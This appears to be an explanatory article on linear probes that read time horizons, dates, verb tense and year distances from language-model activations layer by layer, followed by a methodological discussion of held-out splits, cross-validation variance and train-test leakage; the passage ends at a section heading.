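# Linear probes for explicit temporal information in language models: reading accuracy across layers from small training sets

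## What is a linear probe, and what is explicit temporal information?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a logistic or linear regression, that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to predict some property of the input. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, a weighted sum of those numbers is enough to recover it. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared the probes to thermometers that measure a system at many points without changing it. Researchers now also use probes to look for information about time in language models, such as whether a sentence concerns the coming quarter or the next twenty years, whether its verb is past or future, or what year a person was born.

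### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier token positions to later ones; the other part, a small network that goes by the abbreviation MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so a running sum builds up at every token position, and this running sum is the residual stream:

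output of layer L = input of layer L + attention output + MLP output

The output of layer L is the input to layer L+1. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A probe needs one such vector per example, so the researcher has to pick a position. Researchers usually choose the last token of the relevant text, because attention in these models runs only backwards, so an earlier token's activation contains no information from the words after it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the last token of a name or title. For news headlines, they also tried adding a full stop and using its activation, and the probes improved. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation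 Addition*, averaged the vectors over every token of an answer.

A description such as "the activation at layer 26" is incomplete without the token position, which can affect accuracy considerably. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) first read Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at the end of the formatted prompt, where the chat format always puts the same newline. When they moved to the last token of the answer text, accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%.

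The main data set has 300 pairs of answers, one near-term and one long-term in each pair, for a total of 600 examples. The stored activations form a 600 × 36 × 2,560 array. The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained.

### The probe and its score

Take a single layer, and write h for the activation and y for the label, with y = 1 for "far future" and y = 0 for "near future". The logistic-regression probe computes

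p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 2,560 weights, w·h is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe draws a flat boundary across that direction, with "near" on one side and "far" on the other. The probe is deliberately limited to a flat boundary because a more powerful classifier might compute the label itself from simpler information in h, and we would then learn less about the language model from its success.

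Training means choosing the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term is the L2 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages very large weights. Software often sets the penalty's strength through an inverse parameter, C. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report C = 0.1 for a standard logistic-regression routine in which λ = 1/(2C), so their λ is 5, ten times the routine's default. Because the penalty treats all weights alike, it puts dimensions with small values at a disadvantage, since they need large weights to have any influence. The researchers therefore rescaled every dimension to a common spread before fitting, using only the training examples to compute the scaling.

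With more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class and uses a softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid. A simpler linear probe needs no optimisation. Mráz and Shenk average the activations of the long-term answers, subtract the average for the short-term answers, and use the difference as the probe's direction.

Dates call for a number rather than a class. The common tool is ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression plus the same L2 penalty. In Gurnee and Tegmark's notation, A is the table of activations with one row per example, Y holds the dates, and the weights are

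Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

What the penalty does here is easiest to see one direction at a time. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, split the activations into principal components, which are directions along which the data vary without correlation to one another, and showed that the weight on each is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

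where n is the number of examples. Set λ to zero, and a direction in which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a small accidental covariance. With the penalty in place, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n.

A probe with 2,560 adjustable weights can memorise many of the examples it learned from, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Researchers therefore divide the data into a training set, used to fit w and b, and a test set, used only for scoring. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Cross-validation repeats the division so that each example is used for testing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on 240 of their 300 pairs and tested on the other 60 pairs, or 120 examples.

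A probe's accuracy is meaningful only in comparison with chance, the score it could get without any information about the input. Chance is 50% when there are equal numbers of near and far examples, but if 70% of the sentences in a tense data set are in the past tense, a probe that always answers "past" scores 70%. For dates, the usual score is R², the share of the variation in the dates that the predictions account for. A regression that always guesses the average date scores 0.

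### What the label can be

"Time" can refer to several probe targets. The near-or-far label concerns a horizon, meaning how far ahead a plan or consequence lies. It is coarse and usually comes from how someone wrote the examples. In the Qwen3-4B study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the answer pairs, and the same model and Gemini 3 Flash checked them. No human validated the labels, which the study lists as a limitation.

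Tense is a grammatical property. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) combines three tenses with four aspects (simple, progressive, perfect and perfect progressive) to get twelve verb forms, and trains a multiclass logistic regression at each layer to classify them. Its labels come from an annotated corpus, so they are more reliable than a judgement about whether a plan is long-term.

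Calendar dates are a third kind of temporal information. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines. Emneby and colleagues used birth years. Most of these inputs contain no date. A probe that places "Cleopatra" in the right century, for example, is picking up a fact that the model learned in training. In *The Other Mind* (2025), by contrast, the prompts include two years and the probes predict the distance between them.

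Success on one of these targets does not imply success on the others, even when they look like the same thing. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to estimate which year a model treats as the present. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" to find the year at which future or present verbs overtake past ones. A system prompt with a different year changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%.

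Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their subject as temporal preference, but the model makes no choice in their probe data. Each example is a question followed by one of the two answers, already written out, and they take the activation at the answer's last token. The label gives the time horizon of the supplied answer, so the probe learns to tell long-term text from short-term text. Whether the same direction is related to what the model would choose is a separate question.

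### Explicit and implicit cues

Explicit temporal information is time stated in words, such as "this quarter", "in 20 years", a date or a tense marker. Implicit temporal information is a time horizon the reader must infer. The Qwen3-4B study built a data set of 500 pairs for each kind and used 300 of the implicit pairs for its main probes.

| Cue | Question | Near-term answer | Long-term answer |
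|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Innovation should aim for: | Products we can ship this quarter | Technologies that matter in 20 years |
| Implicit | Organizational focus should be on | Firefighting and troubleshooting | Culture-building and capability development |

A program that searched for "quarter" and "years" could sort the explicit pair correctly without understanding planning. It would fail on the implicit pair, which never refers to time. Sorting that pair requires knowing that troubleshooting deals with today's problem while a culture takes years to build. Implicit examples prevent the keyword shortcut, but they introduce other differences. "Firefighting" is concrete and "capability development" is abstract, so a probe could learn that contrast instead of the difference in time.

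The border between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp either. Mráz and Shenk, who worked on the larger Qwen3-32B, give "containing the spreading damage before it escalates" as a near-term answer without explicit time words, but "before" is at least a borderline time word.

It also matters which kind the probe learned from. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on implicit pairs and then applied the finished probes to explicit ones, so their headline 99.2% is an accuracy on implicit text. Mráz and Shenk went the other way: they trained on 400 explicit questions, then tested on 100 further explicit questions and 300 implicit ones. (The two studies share an author, Justin Shenk, and are not wholly independent.)

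### Layer curves and the meaning of "layer 0"

To make a layer curve, the researcher repeats the procedure at each layer and plots accuracy against layer number. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that means 36 probes, each with its own weights. Each point shows the accuracy of a probe fitted to that layer's activations, so the direction the probe uses can differ from layer to layer. Some curves skip layers. Mráz and Shenk's main sweep tests only every fourth layer from 24 to 48 of a 64-layer model, so a best layer of 28 in their results would not rule out 27 or 30, which they didn't test.

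Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even when the model gains no information about the label. Alain and Bengio made this point about their image networks, where each layer is computed from the one before and so cannot contain more information about the label than its predecessor. Their probes still did better with depth because later layers arranged the same information so that a flat boundary could separate the classes. In a language model, this limit applies to all the token positions of a layer taken together, but a probe usually reads only one position, and attention can bring that position information it did not have before. A rise in accuracy may therefore reflect information being rearranged, information arriving from other positions, or both.

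Layer numbers can be ambiguous. A model with 36 layers has 37 states of the residual stream, which are the initial token vectors (the embeddings) and the output of each layer. Some software calls the embeddings "layer 0", and some uses that name for the output of the first layer. The Qwen3-4B study has 36 sets of activations, which fits either convention if one of the two end states is left out. The one-layer difference hardly matters for a peak around layer 26, but it would change the meaning of the study's accuracy of roughly 80% at layer 0. If layer 0 is the embeddings, the vector for an answer's last token depends on that token alone, so a probe can only exploit associations between certain final words and certain labels. If layer 0 is the output of the first layer, attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the sentence.

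### Decodable, located, used

People take a high probe accuracy to support three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a linear probe can predict the label from the activations of examples it was not trained on. Test accuracy measures this, at least for examples like those in the data set.

A stronger claim is that the information is located at a layer, usually the one with the highest accuracy. This claim depends on whether the differences in accuracy between layers are real and on what "located" means. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, something written at layer 10 may remain readable at layer 30. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that, in every pretrained model it covers, the layer with the best readout differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. Mráz and Shenk decline to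 name a single best layer.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing the information would change the output. A probe's accuracy can't show this, because fitting a probe doesn't change the model's computation. Emneby and colleagues give a clear example with birth years in Llama-2-7B. On the 8,000 prompts used for fitting, an unpenalised regression fitted the years more closely than a ridge probe did. But when they replaced one person's value along the unpenalised probe's direction with another's, the model's predicted decade of birth was no closer to the intended one than it was without the swap. The same swap along the ridge probe's direction, with the penalty chosen for its effect on the output, cut the error roughly in half.

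Which claim is needed depends on the purpose. The project page *What is temporal awareness?* argues that a real-time monitor that needs little compute is possible because temporal scope is linearly readable from a single layer. Decodability is enough for sorting texts by horizon. But the monitor is meant to catch cases where a model's internal horizon differs from the one it states. Accuracy on texts labelled by their wording cannot show that it would do so, because the wording and the label always agree in those texts.

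## What have layer-by-layer probes for time found?

Probes have recovered time horizons, dates, verb tenses and the distance between two years from the activations of open language models. For horizons and dates, the probe's score rises through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. Probes can read tense at earlier layers. For the distance between years, how the score changes across layers depends on how the researcher defines distance.

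### Time horizons in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' 500 explicit pairs cover 25 topics, with 20 pairs each. Many of the topics come from business, such as hiring, product development, market entry and crisis response. The 500 implicit pairs cover ten contrasts, with 50 pairs each, including crisis versus foundation, harvest versus cultivate, tactical versus strategic, fix versus build, and preserve versus transform. The first word of each contrast describes the near-term answer.

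For the implicit pairs, "near" and "far" label the two sides of these contrasts, which won't always match how far ahead someone is looking. An archivist who wants to preserve a collection may be thinking about the next century, but preservation counts as near-term here.

The two language models that checked the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each graded every pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

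- Vocabulary: the implicit answers contain no time words, and the two answers use equally complex language.
- Surface form: the answers match in length and grammatical structure.
- Tone and content: they match in formality, hedging, specificity and sentiment.
- Validity: one answer is clearly immediate and the other clearly long-term, with no second difference between them.

The researchers revised or discarded pairs whose average grade fell below 3.5. This cutoff could miss a specific fault, since a pair with three 5s and a 1 for surface form would still average 4. The matching can also be loose. In one of the study's sample pairs, "Firefighting and troubleshooting" has 32 characters and "Culture-building and capability development" has 43. Claude was also grading its own writing, so it may have missed its habits of phrasing.

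For the main probes, the researchers used 300 of the implicit pairs. In their appendix on data filtering, they explain how they chose several other subsets but give no rule for this one, so we don't know whether all ten contrasts are equally represented. Each pair gave two inputs, one per answer, for a total of 600, all formatted as user messages. They kept both inputs from each pair together in either the training set or the test set.

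Elsewhere in the study, the researchers use the same data sets as multiple-choice questions, where the model sees both answers under labels such as (A) and (B) and has to pick one. The probe data involve no such choice, so the 600 labels don't depend on which answers Qwen3-4B prefers. These probes read only the time horizon of a text in the model's input, which is narrower than the "sense of time" in the title of the project's web page, *Can we read a model's sense of time?*

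The model's own choices are much less orderly. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, often with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time, yet the model picked the ten-year option in 47–53% of cases. The comparison is loose because these prompts differ from the probe data in many ways, but it does show that a model can have a very readable horizon in its activations and still ignore horizons when it chooses.

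### The shape of the Qwen3-4B curve

On the 120-example test set, accuracy is about 80% (about 96 correct) at layer 0. It rises to a plateau above 95% (at least 115 correct) at around layer 17 and peaks at 99.2% (119 correct) at layer 26. Most of the increase occurs by the middle of the network, and the peak is at most four correct answers above the start of the plateau.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic, meaning that accuracy never falls from one layer to the next. This is hard to reconcile with their best layer being 26, because nine more layers follow it. Both claims can hold only if all nine also score 99.2%, which would make layer 26 the first of ten tied layers. They plot the remaining layers but don't list their values.

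In their summary of results, the researchers put the signal at 52.3 percentage points above chance. Subtracting that from 99.2% gives a baseline of 46.9%, so they can't have used the theoretical 50%. They may have used the measured accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels, which they report as approximately 50% at every layer. On the explicit pairs, the layer-26 probe scored above 95%.

The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which doesn't use the labels, and plotted the activations along the first two components. For the explicit pairs, the near-term and long-term answers form visibly separate groups, which the researchers attribute to vocabulary. The first component accounts for 9.5% of the variance at layer 0. For the implicit pairs, the plots show no separation, and the first component accounts for only 2–5% of the variance.

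The difference between near and far accounts for only a small part of the variation between implicit examples' activations. Other properties of the text, presumably including its topic, account for more. The probe can find the temporal direction only because it is trained with labels. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is real but subtle. The evidence for it comes entirely from the labelled probe and its controls, because the unlabelled plots show no sign of it.

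### Dates that the model has to recall

Gurnee and Tegmark, whose probes mostly read dates that the model has to recall from training, worked in 2023 with far larger data sets than the Qwen3-4B study used:

- 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000
- 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020
- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020

Gurnee and Tegmark trained ridge-regression probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller Pythia models. R² on test data rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Larger models scored higher, and the Llama models did much better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this gap comes from the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. That fits the idea that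 these probes read facts the model has recalled, since a probe at any layer can't recover a date of death the model never learned.

Gurnee and Tegmark compared models at a fixed depth, 60% of the way through the layers, which lies on the plateau. They didn't report a best layer. At that depth, Llama-2-70B reached an R² of 0.835 for death years, 0.885 for songs, films and books, and 0.746 for headlines. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.785, 0.788 and 0.564. Because the depth was fixed in advance, a lucky score at one layer can't raise the reported result, as it could if they had picked the maximum.

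An R² of 0.746 is less precise than it may sound. The typical error of a regression is

typical error = spread of the true values × √(1 − R²)

where "spread" is the standard deviation. For the headlines, the square root comes to about 0.5. If the headlines were spread evenly over the period, their standard deviation would be about three years, so the probe would typically miss the date by about a year and a half. This is good enough to place a headline early or late in the decade, but it often won't give the right year.

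Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted small neural networks with 256 hidden units to the same activations, to test whether linear probes missed any date information. The networks barely improved on the linear probes, and sometimes did worse. On headlines in the 7-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.564 with the linear probe and 0.467 with the network. A linear probe can therefore read dates from these activations about as well as a more flexible method can.

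Putting a question before the name, such as one asking for a book's release date, made little or no difference to probe scores in Llama-2-70B. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the names in capitals also lowered them. Probe scores across layers therefore depend partly on the text around the name, even when that text is meaningless.

A probe with thousands of weights might memorise which names belong to which period without learning anything like a timeline. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without whole centuries of historical figures, whole decades of songs, films and books, or whole years of headlines, then tested them on the missing block. They measured proximity error, the share of other items whose predicted dates are closer to an item's true date than its own prediction is. Random predictions give 0.5 and perfect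 ones give 0. For historical figures in Llama-2-70B, the error rose only slightly, from 0.115 with the century in the training data to 0.119 without it. For headlines, it rose from 0.182 to 0.200.

Probes were less accurate on a type of item left out of their training data. In the data on songs, films and books, training without one type, such as books, and then testing on it raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271, which is still far better than random. The probes mostly kept items of the missing type in the right order, but the predicted dates shifted as a group. A probe can therefore have a high R² at some layer and still depend on the mix of items in its training data.

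### Tense, and a curve that moves with the penalty

Tense differs from horizons and recalled dates because the grammar of a sentence often states it outright. *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) studied tense in eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. The researchers extracted simple clauses from grammatically annotated corpora and used software to put each one into the past, present and future. The sentences can be stilted, as in "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation", which has "lack" and "will lack" in the other two versions. The labels are reliable in most of the languages because the software chose the tense, though the researchers acknowledge that their hand-written rules for Hindi and for Thai, whose verbs don't inflect for tense, add some noise.

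The full corpus has 18,580 training examples and 4,646 test examples. For the layer curve, the researchers used sentences without time adverbs such as "yesterday". They took activations at the main verb, not at auxiliaries such as "will", from 33 states of LLaMA-3.1 8B, numbered 0 to 32.

Probing at the main verb affects the early part of the accuracy curve. In English, "lacked" carries its tense in the word itself, so a probe can read it even from the initial token vector. "We lack" and "we will lack" contain the same verb form, so a probe at the verb can tell them apart only after attention has carried information over from "will". French and Spanish mark the future in the verb's ending, so probes for those languages may not depend on that step. A curve that pools all these cases mixes information present from the start with information that arrived later.

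Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that tense could be read from early layers and most robustly from later ones. Their classifier used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and pushes many weights to exactly zero. They tried penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. The probe recovered tense in the early layers when the penalty was weak, but only in later layers when it was stronger.

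The model and the sentences were the same in each case. A heavily penalised probe can use only a few weights, or small ones, so it probably needs a signal that is strong or concentrated in a few dimensions, whereas a lightly penalised probe can add up faint signals from many dimensions. The claim "tense emerges at layer L" is therefore incomplete without the penalty used. The same caution applies to the Qwen3-4B curve, which comes from a single L2 penalty setting.

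The researchers also trained probes on one language and tested them on another. This transfer worked best in the middle-to-late layers, peaking somewhere between layers 20 and 30. The Romance languages transferred well to one another, though French was the weakest of them, and most languages transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai. An intervention experiment in the same study suggested that tense information affects the predicted verb through attention outputs around layer 16. Depending on the measurement, the study's results could place LLaMA-3.1 8B's representation of tense in the early layers, at layer 16, or in layers 20 to 30.

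### The distance between two years

*The Other Mind* fitted linear probes to the same activations with three different labels, each based on a different definition of the distance between two years. It asked ten models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to rate how similar two years between 1525 and 2524 are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt for about 500,000 pairs.

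The log distance treats years as ordinary numbers and compresses large ones:

log distance = |log i − log j|

The reference distance measures from the present, which the researchers set at 2025. For two years on the same side of 2025, it is

reference distance = | log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j| |

and for years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead of subtracted. The Levenshtein distance ignores meaning and counts how many digits have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one year into the other. The years 1999 and 2000 are four edits apart.

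These definitions can give very different results. The years 1925 and 2015 are 90 years apart, as are 1535 and 1625. The two pairs have similar log distances, about 0.05 and 0.06 with natural logarithms, but their reference distances are about 2.3 and 0.2, because 2015 is very close to 2025 while 1535 and 1625 are both far from it.

The curves also differ between models. In the Qwen models, the score for log distance rises in the early layers, then drops sharply while the score for reference distance rises in the middle layers and peaks late. In the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, log distance dominates. In those with 8 and 70 billion, reference distance reaches a similar score by the final layers. Levenshtein distance also becomes important in the later layers of several larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

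*The Other Mind* interprets this as a progression from representing years as plain numbers to representing them as points in time relative to the present. The Qwen curves fit that account best. But the last token of the prompt comes just before the model's rating, and in most of the models reference distance was also the best predictor of the ratings. A late-layer probe for reference distance may therefore be partly reading the rating the model is about to give.

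Using 2025 as the reference point adds some uncertainty. A separate analysis of the ratings gave a reference point of 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers kept 2025 for all models, both for consistency and because they thought other properties of the years had affected these estimates. If 2010 is more accurate for Llama, its reference-distance curve may be too low.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since the 500,000 pairs combine only 1,000 different years. The method section mentions no separate test pairs. Memorisation is less of a concern than in the Qwen3-4B study, because the pairs far outnumber a probe's few thousand weights, but the scores don't show how well a probe would do on years that weren't in its training data.

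### Comparing the curves

| Study | Target | Model | Examples | Metric | Where the curve rises, flattens and peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Near or long-term horizon of an answer | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 600 (480 training, 120 test) | Accuracy, chance 50% | Rises from about 80% at layer 0; flattens above 95% from about layer 17; peaks at 99.2% at layer 26 |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Year of death, release date or publication date | Llama-2 (3 sizes), Pythia (6 sizes) | 37,539 people; 31,321 works; 28,389 headlines | R² on test data | Rises through the first half; flat afterwards; no single peak reported |
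| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | Past, present or future tense | LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18,580 training, 4,646 test (full corpus) | Classification accuracy | Readable early with a weak penalty, later with a strong one; most robust in later layers; transfer between languages peaks at layers 20–30 |
| *The Other Mind* | Distance between two years, defined three ways | Qwen2.5 (6 sizes), Llama 3 (4 sizes) | About 500,000 pairs | Adjusted R² | Qwen: log distance rises early and drops late, reference distance peaks late; larger Llama models: both end at similar levels |

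The difference in metrics is reason enough not to conclude from the last column that models represent time about halfway, or about three-quarters of the way, through their layers. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and by layer 17 the Qwen3-4B probe misclassifies at most five test examples. The near-term and long-term activations could keep moving apart for another ten layers with little effect on accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves flatten well below the maximum of 1, so a plateau in their data is better evidence that the readout has stopped improving.

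The probes also read tokens at different positions in the text. A verb may carry its tense from the first layer, whereas the last token of an answer depends on information from earlier words, and the last token of a similarity prompt depends on information about both years. A later peak in accuracy may only mean that this information took more layers to reach the probed token.

Layer numbers aren't comparable between models either. Layer 26 is about three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B's 36 layers and about four-fifths of the way through LLaMA-3.1 8B's 32. Expressing each layer as a share of total depth puts the numbers on one scale, but it assumes that models with different sizes and training do the same work at the same relative depth. None of these curves tests that assumption. *The Other Mind* sampled only about 25 layers in each of its largest models, so the true maximum could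 lie at a skipped layer.

Comparisons within one model avoid some of these problems. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-4B for a label unrelated to time, the reliability of a multi-step chain of reasoning up to a given point. The accuracy of these probes stays at about 95% from layer 19 to layer 31, a range that includes the layer where the horizon probe peaks. High accuracy in the upper half of this model is therefore not specific to time.

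## How should probe accuracy be estimated from cross-validation and held-out data?

Every point on the Qwen3-4B curve comes from one train-test split of the 300 answer pairs, and another split would have given somewhat different scores. Cross-validation averages over several splits, which makes the result more stable but also changes what it measures. Both methods can give misleading results if the test examples are too closely related to the training examples, or if the test examples influenced the choice of settings.

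### One held-out split

For a single layer, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the 300 pairs and assign 240 to the training set and 60 to the test set.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each of the 2,560 dimensions over the 480 training texts.
3. Rescale all 600 activations with those training means and standard deviations.
4. Fit the probe's weights to the 480 training texts.
5. Label the 120 test texts and count the correct answers.

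The score on the test pairs estimates how often this probe, with its current weights, would be right about new pairs from the same source. The estimate is unbiased if the test pairs did not influence the scaling, the weights or settings such as the penalty.

The score depends heavily on which 60 pairs end up in the test set. Each test text is worth 0.83 percentage points, so a few unusually hard pairs can move the score noticeably. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used one fixed random seed for their split, which makes the result reproducible but doesn't show how much it would change with another seed. Trying several seeds and publishing the best result would be worse, and Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn about that temptation in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*.

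### k-fold cross-validation

The k in k-fold cross-validation is the number of equal parts, or folds, that the researcher makes from the data. With k = 5 and 300 pairs:

1. Shuffle the pairs and divide them into five folds of 60.
2. Set fold 1 aside. Fit the scaling and the probe on the other four folds, then score the probe on fold 1.
3. Do the same with folds 2 to 5, starting from scratch each time.
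4. Average the five scores.

This produces five probes and 600 test predictions, each from a probe that was not trained on that pair. The average accuracy is the share of those predictions that are correct.

That average estimates how accurate this recipe (this layer, this penalty, 240 training pairs) is on average across possible training sets, not how accurate any one of the five probes is. Researchers often finish by refitting on all 300 pairs, which produces an untested sixth probe. Because it has more training data, its accuracy will usually be slightly higher than the cross-validation average. Using ten folds instead of five raises the training share from 80% to 90% and shrinks this discrepancy.

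Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, study ordinary least squares, which is linear regression without a penalty, under the textbook assumption of Gaussian noise with constant variance. They show that, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and the residuals and coefficients are independent in this setting. A cross-validation score from a second data set, with the same inputs but freshly drawn outcomes, would therefore be just as informative about the first model's true error as the model's own score.

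The proof doesn't cover penalised logistic regression. It also doesn't fit the Qwen3-4B probes' 480 examples and 2,560 dimensions, because ordinary least squares needs at least as many examples as dimensions. Still, the proof is a good reason not to treat a cross-validated 97% as the accuracy of the saved probe.

Cross-validation suits claims about a training procedure, such as "a linear probe can read the time horizon at layer 20 from a few hundred pairs." A held-out score is more useful to someone who plans to deploy one saved probe as a monitor, because it directly measures that probe's accuracy.

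Even then, the direct measurement isn't always the more accurate one. Pan and colleagues took 300 records of hourly bicycle rentals, trained a prediction model on part of them, and used about 17,000 further records to find out how good the model really was. When the training part was large and the test part small, the average over many random splits came closer to the model's true error than the model's own test score did. With a small training part and a large test part, the test score tended to be better. In between, a weighted combination could beat both. With 80 records for training and 220 for testing, the test score missed the true error by 2,050 on average and the average over splits by 2,040, while the combinations missed by 1,925 and 1,940. (The true error was 17,665, so all four were off by about 11%.)

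One of the combinations has a simple formula:

combined estimate = (test score/σ² + average over splits/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the single test score, and τ² measures how much the models' true performance varies between splits. If every split yields an almost equally good model, τ² is small and the average gets nearly all the weight. The Qwen3-4B split has a large training part and a small test part, so averaging over splits would probably have given a better estimate even for the one probe the researchers kept. However, Pan and colleagues didn't test probes, and their examples have far fewer input dimensions.

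### Why the spread between folds misleads

The scores from the five folds are not independent, because any two of the five training sets share 180 of their 240 pairs, and every pair used to test one probe is also used to train the other four. The standard deviation of the scores divided by √5 is therefore not a valid standard error, since that formula assumes independence.

Write v for the variance of a single fold's score and c for the covariance between two folds' scores. Then

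true variance of the average = v/k + (k − 1)c/k

expected value of the naive estimate = (v − c)/k

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves c for any number of folds, so the naive estimate is too small if c is positive. Anything that raises or lowers all five scores together, such as an unusually easy set of 300 pairs, doesn't change the spread between them.

Estimating c from the same run and adding it back doesn't work either. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. In the conference version (2003), they also found in numerical experiments that naive estimates can be far below the true variance.

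A very small dependence is enough to matter. Bates and colleagues give the variance in terms of single examples:

variance of the average = a₁/n + ((n/k − 1)/n)·a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n)·a₃

where a₁ is the variance of one example's error, a₂ is the covariance between two examples in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between examples in different folds. The naive estimate keeps only the first term. Suppose that n = 600 and that the errors on any two texts have a correlation of just 0.002. The true variance is then 1 + 599 × 0.002 ≈ 2.2 times the naive one, and the standard error is about 1.5 times too small. For a probe with 95% accuracy, it would be 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9.

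In a simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features. This resembles probing in having far more features than examples. Cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times wider to miss it only 10% of the time.

Repeating five-fold cross-validation with new random folds removes some of the luck of the partition, but it can't remove the luck of having drawn these 300 pairs. The spread of fold scores is still worth reporting as a description, because one fold far below the others may contain a kind of question the probe can't handle. It just shouldn't go on a graph as a standard error. (Intervals for samples of this size come up in the next section.)

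### Leaks between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test examples reaches the probe before it is scored. The most obvious route is through related examples.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues paired their 600 texts so that each pair had the same question with different answers. They kept pairs together when splitting the data to prevent the probe from using the shared question text as a shortcut. If they had shuffled the texts individually, about 80% of the test texts would have had their partner in the training set.

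This leak could lower the score rather than raise it. The two partners have opposite labels, so a linear probe that has learned from one partner to associate a question with "near" will lean towards "near" on the other, where the right answer is "far". Whether the leak raises or lowers the score, the score would no longer measure performance on new questions, so the pair-level split is right.

Leakage between the training and test sets raises the score when related examples share a label. A language model asked for hundreds of answer pairs tends to repeat phrases. If "firefighting" appears in a dozen near-term answers and no long-term ones, a random split will put some of those answers in the training set and some in the test set, and the probe can label the test answers correctly by detecting the word. Splitting by pair doesn't prevent this, because the repeats are in different pairs.

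A researcher could also group the split by contrast, holding out one of the ten contrasts at a time, such as fix versus build, and training on the other nine. This test is harder, so the score would probably fall, but it would be better evidence that the probe reads something the contrasts have in common.

Scaling can also leak information from the test set into training if the means and standard deviations are computed from all 600 texts. The effect is usually small because scaling ignores the labels, but it's easy to avoid. Rios-Sialer and colleagues computed the scaling from the training set alone and reused it when they tested the probes on the explicit data set. In cross-validation, the scaling should be recomputed for each fold from that fold's training texts.

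Feature selection is much more dangerous because it does use the labels. Suppose the labels are random, and a researcher picks the 50 dimensions, out of 2,560, that best separate near from far across all 600 texts, then runs ordinary cross-validation on those 50. By chance, the selected dimensions will each differ between the two classes by about 0.22 standard deviations. Because the researcher used every text to choose them, these differences appear in the test folds as well as the training folds. If the dimensions are independent, the 50 differences together produce an accuracy of roughly 75%. Choosing the 50 dimensions anew inside each training set brings the expected accuracy back to 50%.

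### Splitting by entity and by passage

Two studies of other questions show how the right unit for a split depends on how the examples came about.

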